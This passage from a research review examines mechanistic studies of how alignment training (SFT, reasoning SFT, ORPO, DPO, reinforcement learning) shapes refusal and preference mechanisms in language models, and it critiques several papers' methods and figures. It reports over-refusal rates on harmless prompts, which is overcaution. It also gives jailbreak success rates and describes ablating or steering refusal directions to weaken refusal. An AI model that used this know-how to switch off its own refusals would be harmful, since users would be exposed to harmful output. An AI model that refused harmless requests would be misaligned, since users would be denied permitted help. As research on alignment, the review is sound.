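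Kissane and colleagues therefore argue that in these two families chat training strengthens a mechanism that already exists. Du and colleagues studied the same two families and reported that chat training changes the refusal direction. Both results can be right, because Kissane's group moved the chat model's refusal direction into the base model, while Du's group moved the base model's into the chat model.

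One explanation is that the difference in means is a poor guide to what a base model's refusals depend on. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic and vocabulary, not only in whether the model refuses them. In a model that seldom refuses, the average difference would mostly reflect the topic. The chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones, so its direction would then be a better estimate of the base model's refusal mechanism than a direction computed in the base model. If so, a low cosine similarity like the 0.155 in OLMo 3 doesn't prove that chat training created refusal from scratch. Adding the instruct direction to the OLMo 3 base model, and ablating it there, would be a more direct test.

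It's also unclear where base models learn to refuse. Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining text probably contains chatbot refusals copied from the web. The first LLaMA is nearly free of this problem because its web data predate the release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements unlike those of its chat version, Vicuna, and steering often made it respond that it didn't understand. Ablating the refusal direction didn't stop LLaMA's refusals, and ablating LLaMA's direction in Vicuna didn't stop Vicuna's either. For this model, chat training may well have added something new. However, LLaMA is also weaker than Qwen and Gemma, which could explain the difference just as well as the lack of ChatGPT text.

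### Changing the pretraining

All of these comparisons take the base model as given. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* instead varies how that model is pretrained, using two-layer transformers. Each network had to work out from four short, labelled strings whether to copy a string's first or last token. Some networks practised both tasks equally throughout pretraining. Others started with 90% copy-last examples, and the mix shifted steadily to half and half. The researchers then trained each network to output a special refusal token on one task while continuing to perform the other.

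The pretraining mix affected how selectively the networks refused. Those pretrained on the shifting mix learned to refuse one task and rarely refused the other, while those pretrained on the even mix often refused both, especially early in refusal training.

Ablation and patching suggest that refusal spread where the two tasks shared parts of the network, because refusal training mostly reused the parts that already distinguished the tasks. Networks with the even mix used second-layer attention for both tasks, and ablating it cut accuracy on the two tasks to 52% and 43%. In networks with the shifting mix, ablating it reduced copy-first accuracy to 2% but left copy-last at 99%, because copy-last ran mainly through the MLP. After refusal training, the researchers patched activations from prompts for the refused task into matching prompts for the other task and recorded which patches triggered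 a refusal. In networks with the even mix, the trigger was the attention pathway that had handled both tasks. In the others, attention and the MLP both contributed.

The experiment intervenes on training itself, over many random seeds, and shows that the base model's internal organisation can affect how selectively refusal training works. It has some weaknesses. All 100 networks trained on the shifting mix learned to generalise, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the even mix did, and the refusal comparison uses only those 22. The shifting mix also contained more copy-last examples overall (about 70%), so the two groups differed in more than the order of practice, although starting with copy-first instead gave equivalent results. Reuse is also unsurprising in a network this small, because it has few other parts to use.

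A second experiment used an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". For some networks, the pretraining data contained few rule violations early and many later. For others, the share of violations was constant. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups almost never broke the rules when generating text freely. On prompts built to trigger a particular rule, the networks trained with a constant share assigned noticeably more probability to violations than the others did.

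## The claim that alignment sits in one layer

Du and colleagues called the places where their patches worked "storage locations" for knowledge. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes a similar but bolder claim about human preferences, that alignment in a small Llama model sits in a single bottleneck near the middle of the network. The experiment is clear and can be repeated on one graphics processor, but its results don't support this claim, and one of them contradicts it. If the claim were right, a developer could monitor or repair one layer instead of sixteen.

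### One patch per layer

Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, a base model from Meta with 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15), with its instruct version. The test data were 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better response in each pair. Chaudhury patched the instruct model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the log-probability margin of the preferred response over the other. The effect peaked in the middle layers and was small at both ends.

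Chaudhury offers two further analyses as confirmation. One is a LASSO regression, which tries to predict the effect of patching from 16 distances, one per layer, between the two models' activations at the final token. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $Y$ holds the effects and $X$ the distances. The second term charges for the size of every weight, so weak predictors drop out altogether. Only layer 8 kept a weight.

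The other analysis uses singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of a set of activations. Chaudhury rebuilt the instruct model's layer-9 activations from the top four directions and patched in the result. The average effect was 161.6, against 160.3 for the full activations. From this, Chaudhury concludes that alignment is low-rank as well as localised.

### Trouble in the numbers

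The paper is unclear about which alignment step its experiment tests. Chaudhury labels the patches as going from DPO to base, yet describes the instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). NVIDIA's hosted copy of Meta's model card lists several rounds of training, each with SFT, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled responses) and DPO. Comparing the base and instruct models therefore can't separate the effects of learning from preferences and learning by imitation.

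LASSO gave layer 8 a weight of -0.18. The negative sign means that the more the two models differ at layer 8, the *less* the patch raises the margin, which is a strange basis for saying that the differences at layer 8 carry alignment. The weight is also tiny. Chaudhury standardised the distances but not the effects, so an extra standard deviation of distance goes with a drop of 0.18 in the effect. That is about a thousandth of the 160.3, if the two are on the same scale.

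A single nonzero weight also doesn't imply that only one layer matters. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the distances at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together. When predictors are strongly correlated, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest. With only 80 pairs, it might well have kept a different layer on another sample.

For the low-rank result, Chaudhury writes that the four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table gives 98.6%. If the table is right, the rebuilt activations are nearly the same as the originals and should have about the same effect. The result would be surprising at 15%, because most of the variation in the activations would be irrelevant to the margin. Under either figure, finding that four components suffice doesn't show that alignment training changed only four directions. Chaudhury decomposed the instruct model's activations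 rather than the difference between the two models, and the largest components of a model's activations mostly reflect how it processes text in general.

The size of the effect is suspicious too. The margin is a natural logarithm, so a rise of 160 multiplies the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by about $10^{70}$. Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, so large values are possible, but this is surely more than preference training does to a typical pair. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a margin can rise simply because a patch damages the model and so makes the rejected answer less likely. Suppose a patch made Llama give equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens. Each token of a response would then lower its log-probability by $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$, and the margin would be about 165 if the rejected response were only 14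 tokens longer than the preferred one.

Chaudhury doesn't report the lengths of the responses or their separate log-probabilities. Patching in random noise had almost no effect, which is some evidence that the results weren't simply due to damaging the model. In one variant, patching in the instruct model's activations from the preferred response raised the margin, and in another, patching in its activations from the rejected response lowered it. But these activations encode the words of the response they came from, so they might favour that response whatever alignment training had done. Patching in the *base* model's activations from the preferred response would have tested this.

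The small effect at the last layers is also hard to explain. After layer 15, only the conversion into logits remains, so replacing the whole stream there should give almost exactly the instruct model's output and recover nearly all of the difference between the models. Perhaps the patch covered only part of the stream. Otherwise, the two models must barely differ on these pairs, and the base model with a patched middle layer must prefer the chosen responses far more strongly than the instruct model does. That stronger preference would be an artefact of joining two networks, not evidence of alignment in the patched layer. The instruct model's own margin would show which explanation is right, but Chaudhury doesn't report it.

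The reverse patch is the strongest evidence against the one-layer claim. Writing the base model's activations into the instruct model changed the margin very little. If alignment had to pass through a bottleneck at layer 8, overwriting that layer should have removed it. Chaudhury takes the result as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction, but a simpler reading is that the instruct model doesn't depend on its own mid-layer state.

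### From a working patch to a location

A patch at layer 8 also includes the effects of earlier layers, so even a clean peak there wouldn't show that training had changed that layer. Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they studied the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model from the same family as Chaudhury's. Their main example was the instruction to answer in capital letters. The most important components were attention heads in the middle layers when they patched activations, but neurons in the early layers when they transplanted weights, and the two lists overlapped little.

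Further tests suggest that the middle heads pass on a signal that the early neurons create. Removing a few heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Tracing the inputs of the top 20 heads backwards led to many of the same neurons the weight transplants had picked out, with an average overlap of 51% for the capital-letters task and 35% across six tasks. Sun and colleagues measured success by an internal direction in the middle-to-late layers, so their design favours components that come before it. That bias doesn't explain why the two methods disagreed, since both used the same measure.

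Laubrock found a similar split in judgments of authorship. Joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another showed that the change from SFT came from weights in the early layers, but patches after the text worked only from the middle layers on. For judgments about negated statements, the responsible weights were in the middle layers, so alignment training doesn't always act through the early layers.

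A more general objection is that interventions can succeed in places that have no special connection to a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the strongest published case for this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. It was already known that probes pick out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, and that steering those heads makes its answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads worked much less well, which seems to suggest that truthfulness is localised. But when Wang and Veitch used preference training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as preference training applied across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

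This shows that comparing a favoured location with random ones can mislead when the intervention suits the favoured location better. It doesn't directly refute Chaudhury, because an edit optimised for a location has more freedom than a patch, which can only copy a state that the other model computed.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that carry a fact are also the best ones to edit. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, Hase and colleagues used patching to find the layers that carried the fact, then tried to overwrite it by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. They conclude that finding where a model carries information while it runs is a different problem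 from finding where an edit would best change its output. Repairing alignment at layer 8 would require evidence that edits work well there.

Patches can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

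*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how a silent pathway can produce a convincing result.

The toy network in that 2023 paper has one unit that copies the input but has no connection to the output, and another that connects to the output but is zero for every input. If the input changes from 1 to 3, the units go from (1, 0) to (3, 0), so patching both doesn't change the output. Patching only along the diagonal between them gives (2, 1), which makes the second unit nonzero and changes the output.

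The same thing happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in an MLP layer cut a model's preference between two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer didn't cut it at all. It is therefore worth checking any result where a partial patch has a larger effect than the full one, although according to the same paper this also happened with a validated direction. Chaudhury's values of 161.6 and 160.3 are too close to interpret without error bars.

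How researchers set up the comparison can also create or remove a peak. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. When they disrupted the prompt by adding noise to the subject's name, patching showed a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the name with a similar one, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Cross-model patching needs no disrupted prompt, but researchers must still choose a measure and token positions.

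Finally, results from one pair of models are weak evidence about others. Zhou compared seven models built on Llama-3.1-8B. In OpenMath2, a version fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers raised the margin of its preferred answers by 3.43 logits when given the base model's earlier state and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. In most of the instruction-following models, by contrast, the late layers depended heavily on the model's own earlier layers. Patching studies of refusal have found that effects peak in late layers rather than middle ones, and in the toxicity experiments DPO's effect came from small changes spread across the network.

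### Controls for a claim of localisation

Chaudhury ran several controls, but not the ones that bear most directly on location.

| Control | Problem it would reveal | In Chaudhury's study |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a model's activations into itself | Faulty code | Yes, almost no effect |
| Patch in noise of matching size | An effect that any disturbance would produce | Noise only, size unstated |
| Vary the patch from zero to full strength | An effect that appears only at extreme strength | Yes, the margin rose with strength |
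| Patch in the reverse direction | A state that is sufficient but not necessary | Yes, little change |
| Patch everything except the candidate layer | Other routes to the same behaviour | No |
| Patch only what the layer adds, or transplant its weights | Credit for the work of earlier layers | No |
| Patch one group of token positions at a time | Leaks from the text of the response | No |
| Report both log-probabilities, and let the patched model write | Damage that looks like a preference | No |
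| Repeat with other data, other model pairs and a model tuned on something unrelated | A peak that is particular to one comparison, or common to all fine-tuning | No |
| Compare checkpoints just before and after one step | Credit to the wrong alignment step | No |

The self-patch is a necessary check but an easy one to pass, since copying a state onto itself should change nothing. Having the patched model write its own responses matters because Chaudhury claims that aligned behaviour increased but measured only the probabilities of existing responses. Wang and Veitch point out that a model can assign a higher probability to a good answer than to a bad one and still produce neither.

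Claims about location can pass much harder tests. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then swapped the fine-tuned weights into the original model only at chosen token positions. This leaves the earlier computation intact. Using the fine-tuned weights at just two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. Using them everywhere else recovered almost none. The facts were simple and the training wasn't an alignment step, but the results show that the two places together were both sufficient and necessary, at least for the sentences tested. Chaudhury's layer 8 met only the sufficiency condition, and even that depends on what the margin measured.

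## How the choice of training method changes the internals

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that others had already trained. A researcher can instead train copies of one starting model with different methods, keep everything else fixed, and compare the copies. Two studies from 2026 take this approach, one with refusal and one with general preferences, and a slightly older study compares reinforcement learning with DPO in public models. None of the three keeps everything else completely fixed, and their results conflict on which methods resemble each other.

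### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each.

- Plain SFT imitates example responses.
- Reasoning SFT also imitates examples, but each one begins with a chain of reasoning about whether the request is harmful.
- ORPO imitates the preferred response of a pair and adds a penalty that depends on the rejected one.

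The ORPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the (geometric) average probability per token of the response. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss measures how far the model has moved from where it started. It also keeps the whole SFT loss, which makes it SFT with an addition rather than an alternative to SFT.

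The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences. The version of StrongREJECT used here has 420 prompts, some of which are direct requests while the rest use one of six known jailbreak techniques. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about "killing" a computer process.

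| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
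| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO has the lowest attack success on both benchmarks in all three models, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT in Qwen is only two prompts. A summary table in the paper's appendix lists reasoning SFT as having the strongest reduction, which contradicts these figures. Plain SFT does worst on harmless prompts in all three models. Reasoning SFT is the only method that made a model much safer without making it refuse harmless requests, and it did so only in Gemma.

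### What varied besides the method

ORPO was trained on a different set of prompts from SFT, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched. For both kinds of SFT they used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so they built a set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, apparently with none from Alpaca. With three passes through the data and 128 examples per update, SFT takes about 470 updates with a fifth of the examples concerning safety, while ORPO takes about 260 with all of the examples concerning safety. I expect a model trained only on safety data to resist more attacks, whichever loss was used.

 

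Running SFT on only ORPO's preferred responses would show how much the penalty adds. The over-refusal scores are better evidence that the training method has an effect, because all three models refused fewer harmless prompts after ORPO than after SFT, even though ORPO's training data included few or no harmless prompts.

The comparison between plain and reasoning SFT has the opposite problem, because the prompts and loss are the same and only the text of the example responses differs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, shapes how a model computes refusal, but their most consistent contrast, between reasoning SFT and the other two methods, is mainly a contrast in data. The reasoning chains also came from an earlier project, which generated them with GPT-4o, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to control for the chains'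 length and style.

The three models may also have had different starting points. The paper says all three were base models, but it also describes Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, which was on for reasoning SFT and off for the other methods. A base model wouldn't normally have such a mode, so Qwen may have gone through alignment training before the experiment, which would fit its low starting score on StrongREJECT.

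### Directions, layers and components

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Every method moved the direction away from the base model's. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning SFT. In Gemma, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers. Their closeness makes sense if ORPO is mostly SFT, and it suggests that the text of the training examples affected the direction more than ORPO's penalty did.

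Resampling the prompts barely changed the directions, except in Qwen's early layers, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences. The random seed might explain some of them, because each combination of model and method had only one training run. The differences might also arise because reasoning SFT taught Gemma and Qwen to open every answer with a block of reasoning. At the end of the prompt, those models are about to start reasoning, whether or not they will refuse, so a direction measured there could look different even if the eventual decision to refuse worked the same way. However, Llama often skipped the reasoning and refused directly, and its directions showed the same pattern.

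In their patching experiments, Nguyen and colleagues took activations from a harmless prompt, wrote them into the same model's run on a harmful prompt, and measured the shift from refusing to complying. The effect peaked in the late layers in all nine trained models. They also found positive effects at the first layer in nearly every case, which they take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining. But patches at both ends of the network should work in almost any model that can do the task, as with the knowledge maps of Du and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't patch the base models.

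The results for individual components are more informative. A component's number is positive if the component supports refusal and negative if it works against refusal.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Attention head 25 in layer 30 (-0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (-0.44) | Similar everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) |
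| Qwen | MLPs in the top layers (positive) | MLP in layer 31 (-0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the main influence on refusal shifts from an attention head under SFT to MLPs under reasoning SFT and ORPO. The head still works against refusal in all three versions, but its effect weakens from -0.33 under SFT to -0.20 under reasoning SFT and -0.15 under ORPO. Neither of the other models shows this shift. Qwen relies on MLPs under all three methods, and no single head stands out in Gemma under any of them.

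Nguyen and colleagues also argue that reasoning SFT produces its own type of circuit, dominated by MLPs, in all three models. But the dominant MLP supports refusal in Llama and opposes it in Gemma and Qwen, so it's hard to see these as one mechanism. Qwen's circuits are also dominated by MLPs under every training method, so MLP dominance can't distinguish reasoning SFT in that model.

The measurements are somewhat noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice with identical settings, its responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. Resampling the prompts also changed the ranking of components in Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions, with average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, respectively. This is expected if many components have nearly equal effects, but it means the ranking provides little information.

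The paper's explanation for why some models are vulnerable to certain attacks doesn't fit the component results well. Plain SFT left Llama and Gemma vulnerable to attacks such as role play, which worked on Llama 65% of the time. The paper attributes this to a concentration of refusal in attention heads, but Gemma's SFT version has no such concentration. Internally, it looks much like Gemma's ORPO version, which blocked every StrongREJECT attack.

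### The three-way trade-off

According to Nguyen and colleagues, safe alignment should have three properties, and none of their methods achieves all of them.

- Refusal should be distributed, so that an attacker can't disable it by breaking a few components.
- The model should keep its capabilities when someone steers it towards safety.
- Small local edits, such as a change to one component, should be able to correct its safety behaviour.

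They tested the last two by steering. The table shows some of the results, from no steering to the strongest setting. Capability means accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In the "peak direction" layers, the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations. In the "peak patching" layers, patching had the most effect.

| Model and training | Layers steered | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | MMLU accuracy |
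|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Peak direction | 43.2% to 35.2% | 52.5% to 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Peak direction | 36.0% to 17.2% | 43.0% to 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | Not stated | 3.2% to 2.8% | 45.0% to 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Peak direction | 32.8% to 5.6% | 59.0% to 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Peak patching | 31.2% to 20.4% | 58.5% to 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Peak direction | 16.4% to 7.6% | 49.5% to 34.0% |
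| Qwen, ORPO | Peak patching | 18.8% to 8.4% | 57.0% to 56.5% |

The trade-off is hardest to defend for the Gemma model trained with ORPO. Its refusal is distributed, and steering didn't reduce its MMLU score. Steering it away from refusal cut its refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. It fails the third test only if a correction has to work through a single component, since steering one attention head slightly raised over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues say that ORPO fails on capability because it over-refuses, but their definition of capability doesn't include over-refusal. They also count longer answers against reasoning SFT, though none of the three definitions includes answer length.

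Some of the conflict follows from the definitions alone. If refusal is spread over many redundant components, changing one of them can't do much, so a model can hardly be both fully distributed and correctable through a single component. The definitions don't link capability to the other two properties in this way. Steering hurt Qwen's MMLU score at some layers but not others, and it destroyed Llama's score under all three methods. Llama's SFT version has none of the three properties, which would be surprising if models had to give up one to get the others.

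The test of local edits was also narrow, covering only three attention heads, one in Llama and two in Gemma, although MLPs mattered more in many of the models. Steering the Llama head made the model repeat the question even at zero strength, which should have changed nothing. The same fault may affect the other results. At zero strength, Qwen's ORPO version scored 49.5% on MMLU with the steering code attached to one set of layers and 57.0% with it attached to another, although the scores should have matched.

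Llama's capability scores were low, at 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after reasoning SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, which is barely better than guessing. A damaged model also produces fewer usable answers to harmful requests, so part of ORPO's success in Llama could come from damage. The trade-off was observed in nine models of one size and may not hold for others. Training on preference pairs with reasoning chains, a combination that was not tested, might well give different results.

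### Six methods on models that were already aligned

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared more methods but examined less of how the models use their activations. They trained SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with six preference methods on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses.

PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, and GRPO compares each response with others the model generated for the same prompt. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train on fixed pairs of responses, and SimPO and ORPO do not use a reference model. KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad.

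The models that the paper calls "base" are the public instruct versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a further round of preference training on a finished assistant, which may be quite different from the effect of the same method on a model fresh from pretraining.

To measure how well each model encodes preferences, Sinha and colleagues subtracted the activations for one response from those for another, where one was preferred and the other rejected, and trained a linear probe to predict the order of subtraction. They did this at every layer with 10,000 pairs and report the result from the best layer. They also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, out of 10.

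| Method | Probe, SmolLM | Probe, Llama | Probe, Qwen | MT-Bench, SmolLM | MT-Bench, Llama | MT-Bench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
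| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

KTO and GRPO raised the probe's accuracy in all three models. PPO and SimPO did not change it. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about four to six points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

The probe's accuracy tracks answer quality poorly. KTO raised accuracy by 11 points in Llama, and the MT-Bench score stayed the same. DPO lowered accuracy by four points, and the score rose slightly. ORPO lowered it by six points, and the score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. As with other probes, these results don't show that the model uses the information. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal because they ran no patching or ablation. The training runs are interventions, so the study could in principle show that a method caused a change in what the probe can read, but the runs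 would have to differ only in the method.

The training runs differed in several other ways, including learning rate. ORPO's rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which may have caused Llama's collapse. However, Nguyen and colleagues trained a larger Llama at twice ORPO's rate, changing all the weights instead of training small adapters, and that model still resisted attacks and answered most harmless prompts, though it did badly on MMLU. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the internal structure because they hardly changed the models. The paper comparing the methods doesn't report how well each one learned the preferences it was trained on, so we can't tell whether a method preserved the structure while learning them or just learned very little.

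The probes may not have been tested on the same pairs either, because Sinha and colleagues drew each probe's pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that went with its training method. KTO's version has single responses, and Sinha and colleagues don't explain how they paired them. KTO's large gain, which came with no visible change in the answers, could be partly due to easier pairs. Easier pairs are a less likely explanation for GRPO's gain, because PPO used the same version of the data and showed no gain. Running every probe on one common set of pairs would settle whether differences in the pairs contributed to these gains.

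### Features with impossible numbers

Sinha and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders and compared the activity of one feature per model across the six methods. ORPO made the feature much less active in Llama and Qwen, which the researchers take as evidence that ORPO suppresses representations related to preferences.

This part of the paper contains errors. The stated dictionary has 4,096 features, but the features tracked are numbered 15,132 in Llama, 6,910 in Qwen and 10,154 in SmolLM. Either the dictionary was larger than stated or the features came from some other network. Under the stated settings, training would have lasted about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 allotted to warming up the learning rate. The paper also reports that the median activation of Qwen's feature fell by 400%, but an activation that can't be negative can fall by at most 100%. These may all be slips in the writing,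 but they make it impossible to repeat the analysis from the description.

Even with correct numbers, it isn't clear that the features represent preferences. Sinha and colleagues chose the feature with the highest average activation in each model, after excluding formatting tokens and repeated patterns. That feature remained the most active on average after every training method. A feature that active on all sorts of prompts could easily represent something general.

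Another comparison confounds the training method with the layer measured. The paper reports that feature activations in Llama and Qwen are about four times as large with KTO and ORPO as with the other methods, and infers that these two methods concentrate preferences in a few strong features. But the Llama measurements for KTO and ORPO come from layers 24 and 25, while everything else was measured at layers 11 to 13, and activations generally grow with depth. In Qwen, KTO and the untrained model were measured at the same layer, and total activation was 600 for KTO and 573 for the untrained model.

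Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn a common set of features for two models, and their results suggest that DPO rotates shared features while ORPO weakens them. But between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder features were dead, meaning they never became active, and the sorting of the rest is also doubtful. They scored each feature by how much of its strength lies in the newly trained model, with 0.5 meaning equal strength in both. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, they counted any feature above 0.5 as belonging to the new model alone, which would include features that the two models share almost equally. In the other comparison, ORPO in Llama, the cutoff was 0.78, and that difference alone could make ORPO appear to share more features than other methods.

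### Reinforcement learning and DPO on mathematics

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked at connections between components rather than at features. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so one can draw an edge from each component to every later one that reads the stream. For an edge that carries output $\mathbf{O}$ into state $\mathbf{H}$, they estimated how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if they removed it:

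$$I(\mathbf{O}, \mathbf{H}) = -\,\langle \nabla_{\mathbf{H}} \mathcal{L},\, \mathbf{O} \rangle.$$

This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, so the scores are estimates and no edge is actually removed.

The study used four public pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, each pair being one model before and after further training. Two pairs used GRPO, one used PPO, and one used iterative DPO, which periodically refreshes its preference pairs. The models solved maths problems, and the analysis kept only the problems that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length. "Activation intensity" is the average size of the edge scores. The table shows how it changed when the study scored only the start of each answer, up to 30% of the average length. Three of the four pairs have results at that setting.

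| Models | Training step | MATH | College Math | GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +4.0% | -0.5% | +9.2% | 46.2% to 52.6% |
| Mistral | PPO | +9.6% | +8.1% | +15.0% | 29.1% to 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Iterative DPO | -4.1% | -1.5% | +0.5% | 75.7% to 82.6% |

In the other GRPO pair, intensity rose in all six comparisons that fit in memory. The entropy of the scores, which measures how varied they are, also rose in most cases after reinforcement learning. After DPO, it rose in some comparisons and fell in others. DPO resembled reinforcement learning in its effect on kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme edges stand out from the rest. Kurtosis fell in every DPO comparison.

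Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger and more varied activity explains why reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning. The DPO pair fits this explanation poorly, because it gained 6.9 points on MATH, more than the DeepSeek-Math or Mistral pair, without a rise in intensity. The contrast between DPO and reinforcement learning also rests on this one DPO pair, which has its own base model and training data.

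Intensity may partly measure a model's confidence, because the score multiplies an activation by a gradient that depends on confidence. The loss here is the negative log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. If the model gave a token probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.10 at 90%. A model that becomes less sure of its wording can therefore show higher intensity with activations of the same size. Mistral's results may reflect this effect. Before PPO, its intensity on MATH was about 700 times lower over the first 3% of an answer than over the first 10%, perhaps because its answers open with a stock phrase that it predicts with high confidence. Comparing the models on the same text, at matched confidence, would help to separate changes in activations from changes in confidence.

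To test causation, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning at two sampling temperatures, which set how random the model's responses are. Intensity and entropy rose further at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% compared with 36.5%. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it suggests that temperature affects both the internals and the accuracy. It doesn't show that one causes the other, since better training could improve accuracy and change the edge scores separately. The result also complicates their explanation for DPO's weaker effect. They argue that sampling many different solutions forces a network to use more of its pathways, yet the run with more random sampling developed less internal variety. They respond that too much randomness makes exploration noisy, which is plausible but makes the theory harder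 to test.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

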